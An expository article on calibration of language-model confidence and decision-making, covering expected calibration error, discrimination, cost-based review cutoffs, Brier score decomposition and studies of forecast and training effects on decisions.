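# Decision calibration: when a model's confidence is useful to those who act on it

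## Confidence, calibration and the choices that rest on them

Probability forecasts are decision-calibrated when they correctly predict, for every user in a stated class, the average loss that the user will incur by acting on them. Decision calibration is related to ordinary calibration, which requires, for example, that about 80% of the events given an 80% chance happen. An airline that cancels flights above a certain forecast risk of severe weather relies on something of this kind. So do a doctor who treats patients above a fixed level of risk and software that uses a language model's confidence in an answer to decide whether a person needs to check it.

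That last case can serve as a running example. An organisation has a language model answer 1,000 questions, and either uses each answer as it stands or sends it to a human reviewer. A review costs 1 unit, and an undetected error costs 10. We assume the reviewer is always right, although real reviewers make mistakes. The only information the workflow's owner has about an answer's quality before choosing is the confidence that came with it.

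### Where the confidence comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole string. If three tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the string has probability 0.68. The product shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which here is 0.88. Neither figure directly gives the chance that the answer is right, because the model spreads its probability over many wordings of the same fact, and a true answer in an unusual phrasing can get a low probability. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran into another difficulty when they tried to use token probabilities with written reasoning.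 Once a model has written in its reasoning that the answer is C, that sentence biases the probability it then gives to the token "C".

The alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15 commercial models, asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 with each multiple-choice question and explained that 25 meant guessing among the four options. This method works on any model that accepts text, including those whose makers don't release token probabilities. Models tend to reply with round numbers. On a task about human lifespans, Michael and colleagues found that ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their replies, compared with 61% for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

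Agreement among samples is a third source of confidence. A developer can ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the generation, and if seven of the answers match, the confidence in that answer is 0.7. This takes ten runs instead of one. A developer can also train a second model on past answers marked right or wrong, so that it estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is right. This extra model may not be worth training. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a test on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, in which length-adjusted token probabilities and agreement among samples both gave better calibrated confidence than a trained scorer built on BERT, an older kind of language model.

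These numbers can differ for the same answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model can have well calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements of confidence, or the reverse. They also note that a user or program that reads only the text never sees the token probabilities. Anyone who claims that a model "is calibrated" therefore needs to specify the source of the confidence. The arithmetic that follows works for any of these sources.

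### Calibration and its usual measure

Write Y = 1 if an answer is right and Y = 0 if it is wrong, and let f be the confidence attached to it. The model has full calibration if

E[Y | f = v] = v for every value v that it uses.

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence v, the share that are correct is v. This condition applies to groups of answers. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence, the owner can expect about ten to be wrong but can't tell from the confidence which ten. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, regards such counts as the reason for having probabilities.

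Real models miss the condition by some margin, and the usual measure of the margin is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency, weighted by how often the model states each confidence:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where the sum runs over groups of answers with similar confidence, nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total. Suppose that the model in the running example uses only three values.

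| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Observed frequency | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 460 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 0.80 | 300 | 225 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.04. The model's average confidence is 83.5% and its accuracy is 81.5%, so it is overconfident by two percentage points overall. The ECE is larger because it uses absolute values, so the underconfidence at 0.60 doesn't offset the overconfidence at higher confidence levels.

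Most models use far more than three confidence values, so evaluators sort them into bins to calculate the ECE. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten bins of equal width, and Michael and colleagues added an eleventh for answers at exactly 1.0. The choice of bins affects the result. Pooling the two lower groups in the table gives a merged group with an average confidence of 0.72 and an observed frequency of 0.71, and the ECE drops from 0.04 to 0.02 although the model has not changed. Finer binning doesn't solve the problem. When confidence varies continuously, almost every answer has its own value, and one outcome is very little evidence about a frequency. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) review results showing that in such cases no method can reliably estimate the ECE from a finite sample. A published ECE is best read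 as an estimate that depends on its bins.

### Discrimination

A second model could also get 815 of the 1,000 questions right but attach a confidence of 0.815 to every answer. Its ECE would be zero. A third model, an oracle that gives 1 to its 815 right answers and 0 to its 185 wrong ones, would also have an ECE of zero. In *Beyond ECE*, Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) use these two extremes to show that a model can have a perfect calibration score even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

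The oracle has discrimination, also called resolution, and the flat model has none. Discrimination is how well confidence separates cases with different outcomes. A common measure is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The flat model scores 0.5, the oracle 1, and the model in the table about 0.69.

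Calibration can also worsen while the AUROC stays the same. Halving every confidence in the table gives 0.475, 0.40 and 0.30. The order of the answers does not change, so the AUROC is still 0.69, but the ECE rises to about 0.40. Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that no rescaling that preserves the order of the confidences can change the AUROC, so the AUROC does not measure calibration.

### From a probability to an action

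To act on a confidence, the owner has to know what each action costs under each outcome. A table of those costs for one decision-maker is a loss function. In the running example it reads:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use the answer | 0 | 10 |
| Send it to review | 1 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that the answer is right. Using the answer brings a loss of 0 if it is right and 10 if it is wrong, so the expected loss is 10(1 − p). Review brings a loss of 1 either way, because the reviewer catches every error. Using the answer is therefore at least as good as review when 10(1 − p) ≤ 1, that is, when p ≥ 0.9. The confidence at which the better action changes, here 0.9, is called the cutoff or threshold.

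The same reasoning covers any choice between two actions with two possible outcomes. Let A be the extra loss from using the answer, compared with reviewing it, when it is wrong, and let B be the extra loss from reviewing it, compared with using it, when it is right. Using it is at least as good when (1 − p)A ≤ pB, which rearranges to

p ≥ A / (A + B).

Here A = 10 − 1 = 9 and B = 1 − 0 = 1, so the cutoff is again 9/10. The formula assumes that A and B are both positive. If one action is better whatever happens, the best choice doesn't depend on the forecast. The cutoff depends only on the ratio of A to B, so it is the same whether losses are measured in cents or euros. Rossellini and colleagues use this to scale the losses so that A + B = 1, which makes A the cutoff.

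Cutoffs differ between users of the same model. If an undetected error cost 100, the cutoff would be 0.99 and the owner would review every answer in the three-value table. If it cost 2, the cutoff would be 0.5 and the owner would review none of them.

With the original costs, the owner uses the 500 answers at 0.95 and reviews the rest. Forty of the 500 are wrong, which costs 400, and the 500 reviews cost 500. The total is 900, compared with 1,000 for reviewing everything and 1,850 for using everything. The flat model puts every answer below the cutoff, so its owner pays for 1,000 reviews, while the oracle's owner pays for 185. The flat model and the oracle both had an ECE of zero, and the whole difference in their costs comes from discrimination.

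The derivation treats p as the true probability that the answer is right, but the owner has only the model's stated probability to use in its place. Using it means taking the forecast at face value and choosing the action that would be best if the stated probabilities were true. Calibration is supposed to justify this, so it matters how well calibrated current models are.

### How well calibrated current models are

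Developers seldom publish measurements of their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no measurement of calibration. They say they may have missed isolated cases. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 was an exception, and showed that calibration got worse when the company trained the model on human ratings of its answers. Benchmark scoring may partly explain why developers seldom report calibration. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

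Outside measurements of calibration vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* has 200 unpublished questions: spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, recall of single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. Over three runs, ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard reasoning setting, 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The spread between runs was 0.01 or more, so these figures can't be used to rank the three models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, was clearly worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.344, and got 55% of its answers right. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, had an ECE of 0.053, though one person's result is weak evidence about people in general.

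The same models can look quite different on harder questions. On the public leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has 46% accuracy and a calibration error of 51 points. The leaderboard uses a root-mean-square error, which gives large gaps extra weight, so the number is not an ECE. But because no gap can exceed 1, a root-mean-square error of 0.51 implies an average gap of at least 0.26 over the same bins, three times the model's ECE on *ConfidenceBench*. The organisers admitted questions only if several leading models had failed them, which probably makes the models look worse than they would on ordinary work. Results have still improved since the exam first appeared, when the models tested had calibration errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. The most accurate model on the leaderboard now has 55% accuracy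 and an error of 39, and the runner-up has an error of 20.

Difficulty explains much of this variation. Michael and colleagues found that 11 models from 2024 and 2025 stated an average confidence of 88% but got 79% of answers right, with the overconfidence concentrated in the hard questions. In their lifespan task, the models guessed a person's age at death and stated how likely the guess was to fall within a given number of years. Official mortality tables supplied the true probabilities. The models claimed 34% on average for a margin of one year, when the true figure was 10%, and 80% for a margin of twenty years, when it was 92%. They adjusted their confidence for difficulty, but not by enough. An ECE therefore applies to a model on a particular set of questions, and a model that is mildly underconfident on one set can be severely overconfident on a harder one.

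A single score can also hide where on the confidence scale a model is miscalibrated. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.12 for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 on a task of filling gaps in proofs. At the highest confidence level, where a strict cutoff lets answers through without review, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1.

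The owner of the 1,000 answers is in much the same position. Their costs set a cutoff of 0.9. They may also have an ECE of 0.04, measured over the whole range of confidence without any particular costs in mind. Can they infer from a good calibration score that the cutoff will serve them?

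## What calibration guarantees to someone who acts on it

If a model is fully calibrated, a user who takes its confidences at face value does at least as well as with any other rule based on the same confidences, and can work out the average loss in advance. Both results hold for every loss function. Real models only approach full calibration, but the ideal case shows what a user can gain from it.

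### The two guarantees

Let ℓ(a, y) be the loss from action a when the outcome is y (as before, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). A decision rule δ assigns one action, δ(v), to each forecast v.

Take all the cases with forecast v. The rule chooses the same action for every one of them, and because the forecasts are calibrated, the event happens in a share v of them. Their average loss is therefore

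v × ℓ(δ(v), 1) + (1 − v) × ℓ(δ(v), 0).

This expression contains only the forecast and the costs, so a user can compute it before any outcome is known. The loss the forecast predicts for the rule equals the average loss that occurs, both in each group and, averaged over the groups, in the whole population.

A user who treats the forecast as the true probability chooses, for each v, the action that minimizes this expression. Since the expression is also the average loss that occurs, no other rule can have a lower average loss in any group, or overall. The argument works for any number of actions. With more than two outcomes, v becomes a list of probabilities, one for each outcome.

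Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call the two guarantees "accurate loss estimation" and "no regret". Regret is the extra loss of a decision rule compared with the best rule in a stated set of alternatives. Here, that set contains every rule that maps forecasts to actions. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, call the same guarantees "no surprises" and "no regrets", and call the face-value choice the best response.

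Suppose the owner of the 1,000 answers replaces the model's three confidence values with the observed frequencies, so 0.95 becomes 0.92, 0.80 becomes 0.75 and 0.60 becomes 0.65. The forecasts are now calibrated on these answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Loss if all used | Loss if all reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 500 | 400 | 500 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 750 | 300 |
| 0.65 | 200 | 700 | 200 |

With two actions and three forecasts there are eight possible rules. The cutoff of 0.9 selects the action with the lower loss in each row, which gives the same total of 900 as before, and the other seven rules all give a higher total. The owner could also have predicted the 900 by adding an expected loss of 0.8 for each of the 500 answers used to a loss of 1 for each of the 500 reviews. With the original confidences, the owner would still have had no regret but would have expected a loss of only 750,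 because an answer at 0.95 has an expected loss of 0.5.

An accurate estimate matters most when outcomes arrive late or never. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a hospital that can't follow up on all its patients. The workflow's owner has the same problem because nobody checks the answers that skip review.

Regret compares rules that use the same forecasts, so zero regret doesn't mean low loss. The flat model, which gives every answer a confidence of 0.815, satisfies both guarantees even though its owner has to review everything.

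### Regret as a test of calibration

Conversely, if forecasts are miscalibrated at some value, a user whose cutoff lies between the stated confidence and the observed frequency will regret trusting them. The original model's answers at 0.95 confidence were right 92% of the time. If an undetected error costs 15, the cutoff is 14/15, or about 0.933. An owner with these costs uses the answers at 0.95 and loses 600, although reviewing them would have cost 500.

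This equivalence goes back to *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997), which studies two players who play a game repeatedly. Each player forecasts the other's next move and chooses the best reply to that forecast. Foster and Vohra proved that if both sets of forecasts are calibrated, play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, the players act as if an umpire had privately recommended a move to each of them, and neither could gain by replacing one recommended move with another whenever it came up.

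Researchers now express this condition as the absence of swap regret. A player has swap regret if they would have done better by choosing some other action b in every round in which they chose action a. In *Predict to Minimize Swap Regret for All Payoff-Bounded Tasks*, Hu and Wu (2024) credit Foster and Vohra with observing that a sequence of forecasts is calibrated if and only if no user who acts as if the forecasts were the true probabilities has swap regret, whatever their actions and payoffs. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove a version for any finite number of outcomes and all bounded payoffs.

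A forecaster can offer such a guarantee without understanding the events. Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can get arbitrarily close to calibration on any sequence of events, even one chosen to make the forecaster miscalibrated. Foster and Hart (2023) take this as a reason to doubt that calibration is a test of expertise. Calibration is still useful to the person acting on the forecast, who needs the probabilities to match the frequencies and may not care how the forecaster achieves this.

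### Forecasting for many users

A forecast provider usually doesn't know its users' loss functions. Zhao and colleagues imagine a company that sells a model for recognising skin diseases to many clinics. The clinics' loss functions differ because they offer different treatments, and a clinic's loss function changes when a new treatment becomes available. If the model is fully calibrated, the company can sell the same forecasts to every clinic, and each clinic can apply its own cutoff. Full calibration is hard to achieve when there are many possible diagnoses, so Zhao and colleagues defined decision calibration, a weaker requirement for a limited class of users.

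Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, make the general case for separating forecasting from deciding. They describe a traveller who lands in a new city and hears a rain forecast. Locals may have learned from experience which forecasts call for an umbrella, but the traveller has no such history. If every city's forecasts are calibrated, the traveller can use the same rule everywhere. A timid person might take an umbrella above 20% and a hardy one only above 99%, and the forecaster doesn't need to know either threshold.

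The same separation can work inside a company. A forecasting team can choose the statistical model while a decision team keeps track of costs and constraints, with only a calibrated probability passing between them. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer that had relied for years on an old, uncalibrated forecasting model. The team that placed the orders had learned to buy more than it forecast. When the company switched to a neural network that was both more accurate and calibrated, it lost money until the ordering team stopped buying extra.

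The story also shows that a user with enough experience can correct a miscalibrated forecast. If a model halved all its confidences and the owner knew it, the owner could double them and lose nothing. Höltgen quotes Perdomo and Recht, who conclude that calibration adds little beyond giving everyone a shared way to read the numbers. Höltgen disagrees, arguing that when two forecasts separate cases equally well, the calibrated one leads to better decisions. Perdomo and Recht's position is reasonable for someone with a long record of forecasts and outcomes, who can easily make the correction, and Höltgen's is reasonable for a new user, who has no way to make it. Foster and Hart add that the right correction can drift over time, so the traveller's rule from one visit may fail on the next.

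They also say that the separation produces a globally optimal outcome, but this is true only among decisions based on the forecasts the first team supplies. A forecasting team that knew the costs could focus on telling apart the cases near the cutoff, where better information would change the decision.

### What the guarantees depend on

Jessica Hullman (2024) warns in a blog post against reading the result as "calibration is all you ever need". She writes that the claim "can seem to border on tautological" if we judge decisions by their expected value and assume that the user has only the forecast to go on. The claim's practical value depends on how often these and several other premises hold.

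Calibration has to hold at each stated value, because both guarantees can fail if it holds only on average. Suppose a model gives 500 answers at 0.95 and 500 at 0.75, and gets 85% right in each group. Its average confidence, 0.85, matches its accuracy. An owner with a cutoff of 0.9 uses the answers at 0.95 and reviews the rest, expecting a total loss of 750. The actual loss is 1,250, more than the 1,000 from reviewing everything.

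The guarantee requires the user to choose based on the forecast alone. If the choice also depends on something related to the outcome, the loss can be higher or lower than predicted. Foster and Vohra illustrate this with matching pennies, a game where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each player gives the other a 50% chance of showing heads, so both moves look equally good. Both break the tie by showing heads in even rounds and tails in odd ones. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated and imply that each player will break even, but the coins match every time, so the same player always loses. Extra information can also help, as when a doctor notices something about a patient that isn't in the model's data.

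The forecast has to cover every outcome that affects the loss. Otherwise users can misjudge their losses even when the forecast is calibrated for the event it describes. Höltgen mentions wind, which makes an umbrella less useful, so the chance of rain alone doesn't determine the value of carrying one. If some errors in the running example caused much larger losses than others, and those errors were concentrated among the high-confidence answers, the owner would underestimate the losses from using those answers.

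The user also has to want the lowest expected loss and take the number at face value. A user with another goal may be better served by a different rule. Höltgen notes, for example, that someone who wants above all to avoid the worst outcome should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above zero. A user who second-guesses the number may choose a worse rule. An owner who wants the lowest expected loss but treats a calibrated 0.92 as 0.85 will review all 1,000 answers and incur a loss of 1,000 instead of 900.

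Neither guarantee carries over to new cases unless they resemble those used to check calibration, because the frequencies behind the forecasts may have changed. A large random sample of the whole population is rarely misleading. Höltgen calculates that if forecasts are too high by 0.2 on average over a population, at most 0.4% of the possible samples of 500 cases would show an average error below 0.05. But this calculation doesn't apply when an owner checks a model on easy questions and deploys it on hard ones. Hullman suspects that in fields such as medicine, people still check calibration mostly before deployment and only occasionally afterwards.

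Finally, acting on the forecast must not change the outcome. If it does, the frequencies that made the forecast calibrated may no longer apply. The running example meets this condition, because sending an answer to review doesn't change whether the model got it right. A bank that refuses credit to customers with a high forecast risk of bankruptcy may not meet it, because the refusal could push some of them into bankruptcy. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) gives an extreme case, in which a person sees each forecast and makes the event happen only if the forecast was below 50%, so every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points. Foster and Hart show that a weaker property, continuous calibration, can hold even then. It pools days with nearly equal forecasts, so it suits users whose behaviour changes gradually with the forecast instead of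 jumping at a cutoff.

### Averages and single cases

Even when all these conditions hold, both guarantees apply only to averages over a population. The calibrated model predicts a loss of 0.8 for each answer used at 0.92 confidence, but the actual loss on each answer is either 0 or 10. The total would also vary from batch to batch. For a new batch of 500 from the same population, the predicted total is 400. If the errors are independent, the number of errors has a standard deviation of about 6, so a total loss of 340 or 460 would not be unusual.

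Calibration also doesn't settle what the probability for a given case should be. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that two calibrated forecasters can give different chances of rain for tomorrow, one 60% and the other 30%, because each groups tomorrow with a different set of days. Two calibrated models could likewise give a patient risk estimates on opposite sides of a doctor's treatment cutoff, so the doctor would treat the patient under one model but not the other.

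Averages can conceal errors about particular kinds of people too. Gopalan and Hu describe a disease model that is calibrated over all patients but not over the few with a certain medical history, who barely affect the overall figures. Doctors also have to answer for individual decisions, sometimes in court. As Hullman notes, they may need to show that nobody could have made a better decision with the information available at the time, and a model's calibration doesn't establish that.

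## Why good calibration is neither enough nor always needed

A calibrated forecast can be little help in choosing which answers to review, while a miscalibrated one can lead to the right choice every time. Suppose a new batch of 1,000 answers has 800 right and 200 wrong. Forecaster A gives every answer a confidence of 0.8. Forecaster B gives each right answer 0.95 and each wrong one 0.6. A review still costs 1 and an undetected error 10, so the owner uses an answer without review only if its confidence is at least 0.9.

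| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.16 |
| Answers sent to review | 1,000 | 200 |
| Loss the forecast predicts | 1,000 | 600 |
| Loss that occurs | 1,000 | 200 |

B's ECE comes from a gap of 0.05 on 800 answers and a gap of 0.6 on the other 200.

Like the flat model in the first section, A satisfies both guarantees that come with calibration. Its owner reviews every answer, and both expects and incurs a loss of 1,000. The only other fixed rule, using every answer, would lead to a loss of 2,000, so reviewing everything is the best use of a forecast that doesn't distinguish between individual answers.

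B does break a guarantee. Its owner expects to lose 0.5 on each of the 800 answers used and 1 on each of the 200 reviews, for a total of 600, which is three times the actual loss. The owner still loses only a fifth as much as A's owner, because B's confidence errors leave every answer on the correct side of the cutoff.

This is partly luck. Suppose an overconfident version of B gave 0.99 to the right answers and 0.95 to the wrong ones. It would separate the two groups just as well, but all 1,000 answers would be above the cutoff and the owner would lose 2,000, twice as much as with A. Someone who uses the forecast without adjusting it needs both discrimination and confidences that fall on the correct side of the cutoff.

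### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to measure calibration and discrimination on a single scale. He started from the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence f and the outcome Y:

BS = E[(f − Y)²].

Lower scores are better. Let g be the observed frequency of right answers among those with confidence f. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gives the derivation in two steps. Within each group of answers that share a confidence, the average squared difference equals the variance of the outcomes plus the squared gap between f and g. Averaging over the groups gives

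BS = E[Var(Y | f)] + E[(f − g)²].

The law of total variance then splits the first term into Var(Y) − Var(g), so that

BS = Var(Y) − Var(g) + E[(f − g)²].

The first term is the base-rate uncertainty, which depends only on the share of right answers. The second is discrimination, or how much the observed frequency varies across confidence levels. The third is the calibration error, which, unlike the ECE, squares the gaps.

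| | Base-rate uncertainty | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0.160 | 0 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Forecaster B | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.074 | 0.074 |
| Overconfident version of B | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.181 | 0.181 |

A forecaster that always states the overall share of right answers, as A does, has a Brier score equal to the base-rate uncertainty. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) therefore counts a forecast as useful only if its discrimination exceeds its calibration error. B passes this test, but the overconfident version of B does not.

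The terms also show what could be achieved by recalibration, which adjusts stated probabilities using held-out data. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) presents the terms as comparisons between the original forecast, a recalibrated version and the constant base rate. Recalibrating A would change nothing, but recalibrating B would turn its two values into 1 and 0 and reduce its Brier score to zero.

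The three-value model from the first section looks more realistic. Its base-rate uncertainty is 0.1508, its discrimination 0.0122 and its calibration error 0.0017. Perfect recalibration would lower its Brier score only from 0.1403 to 0.1386. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) describes discrimination as the part of the uncertainty that the forecasts explain, and here that part is about 8%. The developer of such a model could gain much more from a better signal of which answers are wrong than from further work on calibration.

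Murphy's discrimination term is a variance, so it doesn't depend on whether the right answers get the higher scores. If B gave 0.6 to the right answers and 0.95 to the wrong ones, the term would still be 0.160, but the AUROC would fall from 1 to 0. The owner would review all the right answers and use all the wrong ones, at a cost of 2,800. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, treat the order of a model's scores and their size as separate questions. They also point out that the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so a good Brier score can't be attributed to calibration alone.

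### Forecast scores and the losses of particular users

The Brier score has a direct link to decisions. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2018), in *Threshold Choice Methods*, consider users whose cutoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and who all take the forecast at face value. The researchers scale each user's costs so that the cost of using a wrong answer and the cost of needlessly reviewing a right one add up to 2. The average loss of these users is then exactly the Brier score. (In the running example this counts only the loss beyond what an owner who knew the outcomes would pay.)

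Take B's score of 0.074. Users with cutoffs between 0.6 and 0.95 make no mistakes, and they include the owner of the running example, whose cutoff is 0.9. Users with lower cutoffs use the 200 wrong answers, which adds 0.072 to the average loss, and those with higher cutoffs needlessly review the right answers, which adds 0.002. Because a Brier score averages losses over users with different cutoffs, a forecast can be bad for most of them but ideal for one.

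In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig (2026) tested how much this matters in weather forecasting. They compared two systems that each produce 50 possible versions of the coming weather. IFS ENS, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, solves physical equations, while Arches is a machine-learning model trained on past weather. They first scored both systems' forecasts for Europe in 2021 in the usual way, mainly with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a counterpart of the Brier score for quantities such as temperature. They then simulated users who chose the action with the lowest expected cost under each forecast, and recorded the resulting costs.

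Some of the simulated users were farmers deciding whether to protect crops from frost. Raeth and Ludwig varied the temperature at which the crop dies, from −4 to 4 °C, and the cost of a missed frost relative to needless protection. Fifteen days ahead, the two systems had similar CRPS, but using Arches lowered costs by up to 15% for farmers with hardy crops and raised them by up to 11% for farmers with sensitive crops. The pattern for heat protection was similar but weaker, with Arches saving up to 9% ten days ahead when the danger threshold was high. Wind-farm operators, who had to promise an amount of power in advance, paid about the same with either system. One day ahead, the lead time that matters most for selling wind power, Arches had slightly worse CRPS but led to slightly lower costs.

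Raeth and Ludwig suggest that the wind results stayed close to the usual scores because operators' decisions depended on the whole range of wind speeds. A frost decision depends on a narrow band of temperatures, and a score averaged over all temperatures may reveal little about that band. Confidence has the same problem when the average error is small but the errors fall at a user's cutoff.

The researchers also measured how far predicted losses were from actual losses, and the systems' ranking on this measure also changed with the task. This evidence is harder to interpret because they took the difference for each forecast before averaging. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts, which predict losses correctly only on average, would show a gap.

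The observed costs are also limited as evidence because Raeth and Ludwig found no published cost functions for weather decisions and had to make up plausible ones. They checked the two systems against different records of the weather, and the percentages above are the largest differences across many versions of each task. The study shows that a ranking by forecast score can fail for a particular user, but not how often this happens in practice.

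### When the order of cases is enough

Some users never compare the confidence with a cutoff derived from costs. Suppose the organisation has reviewers for exactly 200 answers, and every error costs the same. The best plan is to review the 200 answers with the lowest confidence, whatever the numbers are. B, its overconfident version and a version with every confidence halved all put the 200 wrong answers at the bottom, so each leads to a total cost of 200. A's perfect calibration doesn't help here, because A doesn't rank the answers. Its owner has to pick 200 at random, which catches about 40 errors and leads to a total cost of about 1,800.

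A measure of order such as the AUROC is the natural way to compare models for users like this. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove a version of this for a crowd with evenly spread cutoffs, in which each user reviews a share of cases equal to their own cutoff. A user with a cutoff of 0.9, for example, reviews the least confident 90%. The average loss is then

(share right) × (share wrong) × (1 − 2 × AUROC) + 1/3,

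so it falls in a straight line as the AUROC rises. But even a perfect order leaves a loss of 0.173 in the example, more than the 0.074 from taking B's miscalibrated numbers at face value. The users fix the number of reviews without knowing how many answers are wrong, so they often review too many or too few. Order is all a user needs when something outside the forecast, such as the reviewers' working hours, already fixes the number of reviews. Otherwise the user needs another way to decide where to stop.

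### Inherited and re-tuned cutoffs

An owner can find the cutoff by experiment, trying different values on answers already marked right or wrong and keeping the one with the lowest loss. For the overconfident version of B, any cutoff above 0.95 and up to 0.99 separates the groups perfectly and reduces the loss from 2,000 to 200. A cutoff chosen this way is re-tuned. If the owner instead keeps 0.9, because the costs imply it or because it worked for an earlier model, the cutoff is inherited.

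Re-tuning the cutoff removes the loss due to miscalibration. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that if every user in the evenly spread crowd uses the best possible cutoff, the average loss equals the Brier score without its calibration error. This requires that answers with higher confidence are right at least as often as answers with lower confidence. The calibration error, Murphy's calibration term, is then the average extra loss from taking the forecast at face value instead of using the best cutoff. It is zero for a fully calibrated model.

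Which of two models is better can therefore depend on how users set their cutoffs. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested two simple classifiers on the same data. A naive Bayes model had an AUROC of 0.79 but poorly calibrated scores, and a decision tree had an AUROC of 0.67. The table gives their average losses over evenly spread costs.

| How users set the cutoff | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
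| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| From their costs, at face value | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| To flag a share of cases equal to the cost-based cutoff | 0.188 | 0.248 |
| At the best value in hindsight | 0.095 | 0.209 |

The tree is better for users who take the predicted probabilities at face value, and naive Bayes is better for those who use only their order. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the last row optimistic because nobody can choose a cutoff for new cases with hindsight.

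*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same distinction to identify the kind of damage a training method does. A language world model reads a description of a situation and an action, and gives a probability for each possible outcome. In the paper's simulation, a robot arm pushes a small cube towards a goal past a protected object. Each push can end in 12 ways, nine of which count as hazards because the cube falls or the object gets hit. The researchers computed the true probabilities by running each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on these probabilities until its estimates of the chance of a hazard on unseen layouts were off by an average of only 2.4 percentage points.

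They then trained the accurate model further on comparisons. For each one, the simulation produced an outcome and an automated judge picked whichever of two candidate descriptions was closer to it. The Bradley–Terry method, widely used to learn from preferences, raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. But a candidate can win by resembling the outcome even if it never occurs itself. Training this way moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that none of the 80 combinations produced. A second method used the same comparisons but accounted for the judge's rule and left less than 1.5 points on such outcomes.

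To measure the effect on decisions, Shi and colleagues let the robot push only if the model's hazard probability was at or below a cutoff. They scored each push as its chance of success minus three times its chance of a hazard, in percentage points, and scored a refusal as zero. They chose an inherited cutoff of 0.23 for the original model, then re-tuned it for each trained model on separate layouts with known probabilities.

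| Model | ECE of hazard probability | Good pushes refused (% of all cases) | Value, inherited cutoff | Value, re-tuned cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.015 | 1.7% | 13.21 | 13.21 |
| Bradley–Terry, run 1 | 0.077 | 12.8% | 10.26 | 13.37 |
| Bradley–Terry, run 2 | 0.095 | 13.2% | 10.28 | 13.06 |
| Judge's rule known, run 1 | 0.027 | 1.7% | 13.44 | 12.65 |
| Judge's rule known, run 2 | 0.019 | 1.5% | 13.44 | 13.31 |

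At the inherited cutoff, the robot scored about 3.2 points less per decision with Bradley–Terry training than with the second method, because inflated hazard probabilities led it to refuse pushes it should have made. Raising the cutoff to 0.46 in one run and 0.42 in the other removed this shortfall, so the training had damaged the model's calibration but largely preserved its ranking of cases by risk.

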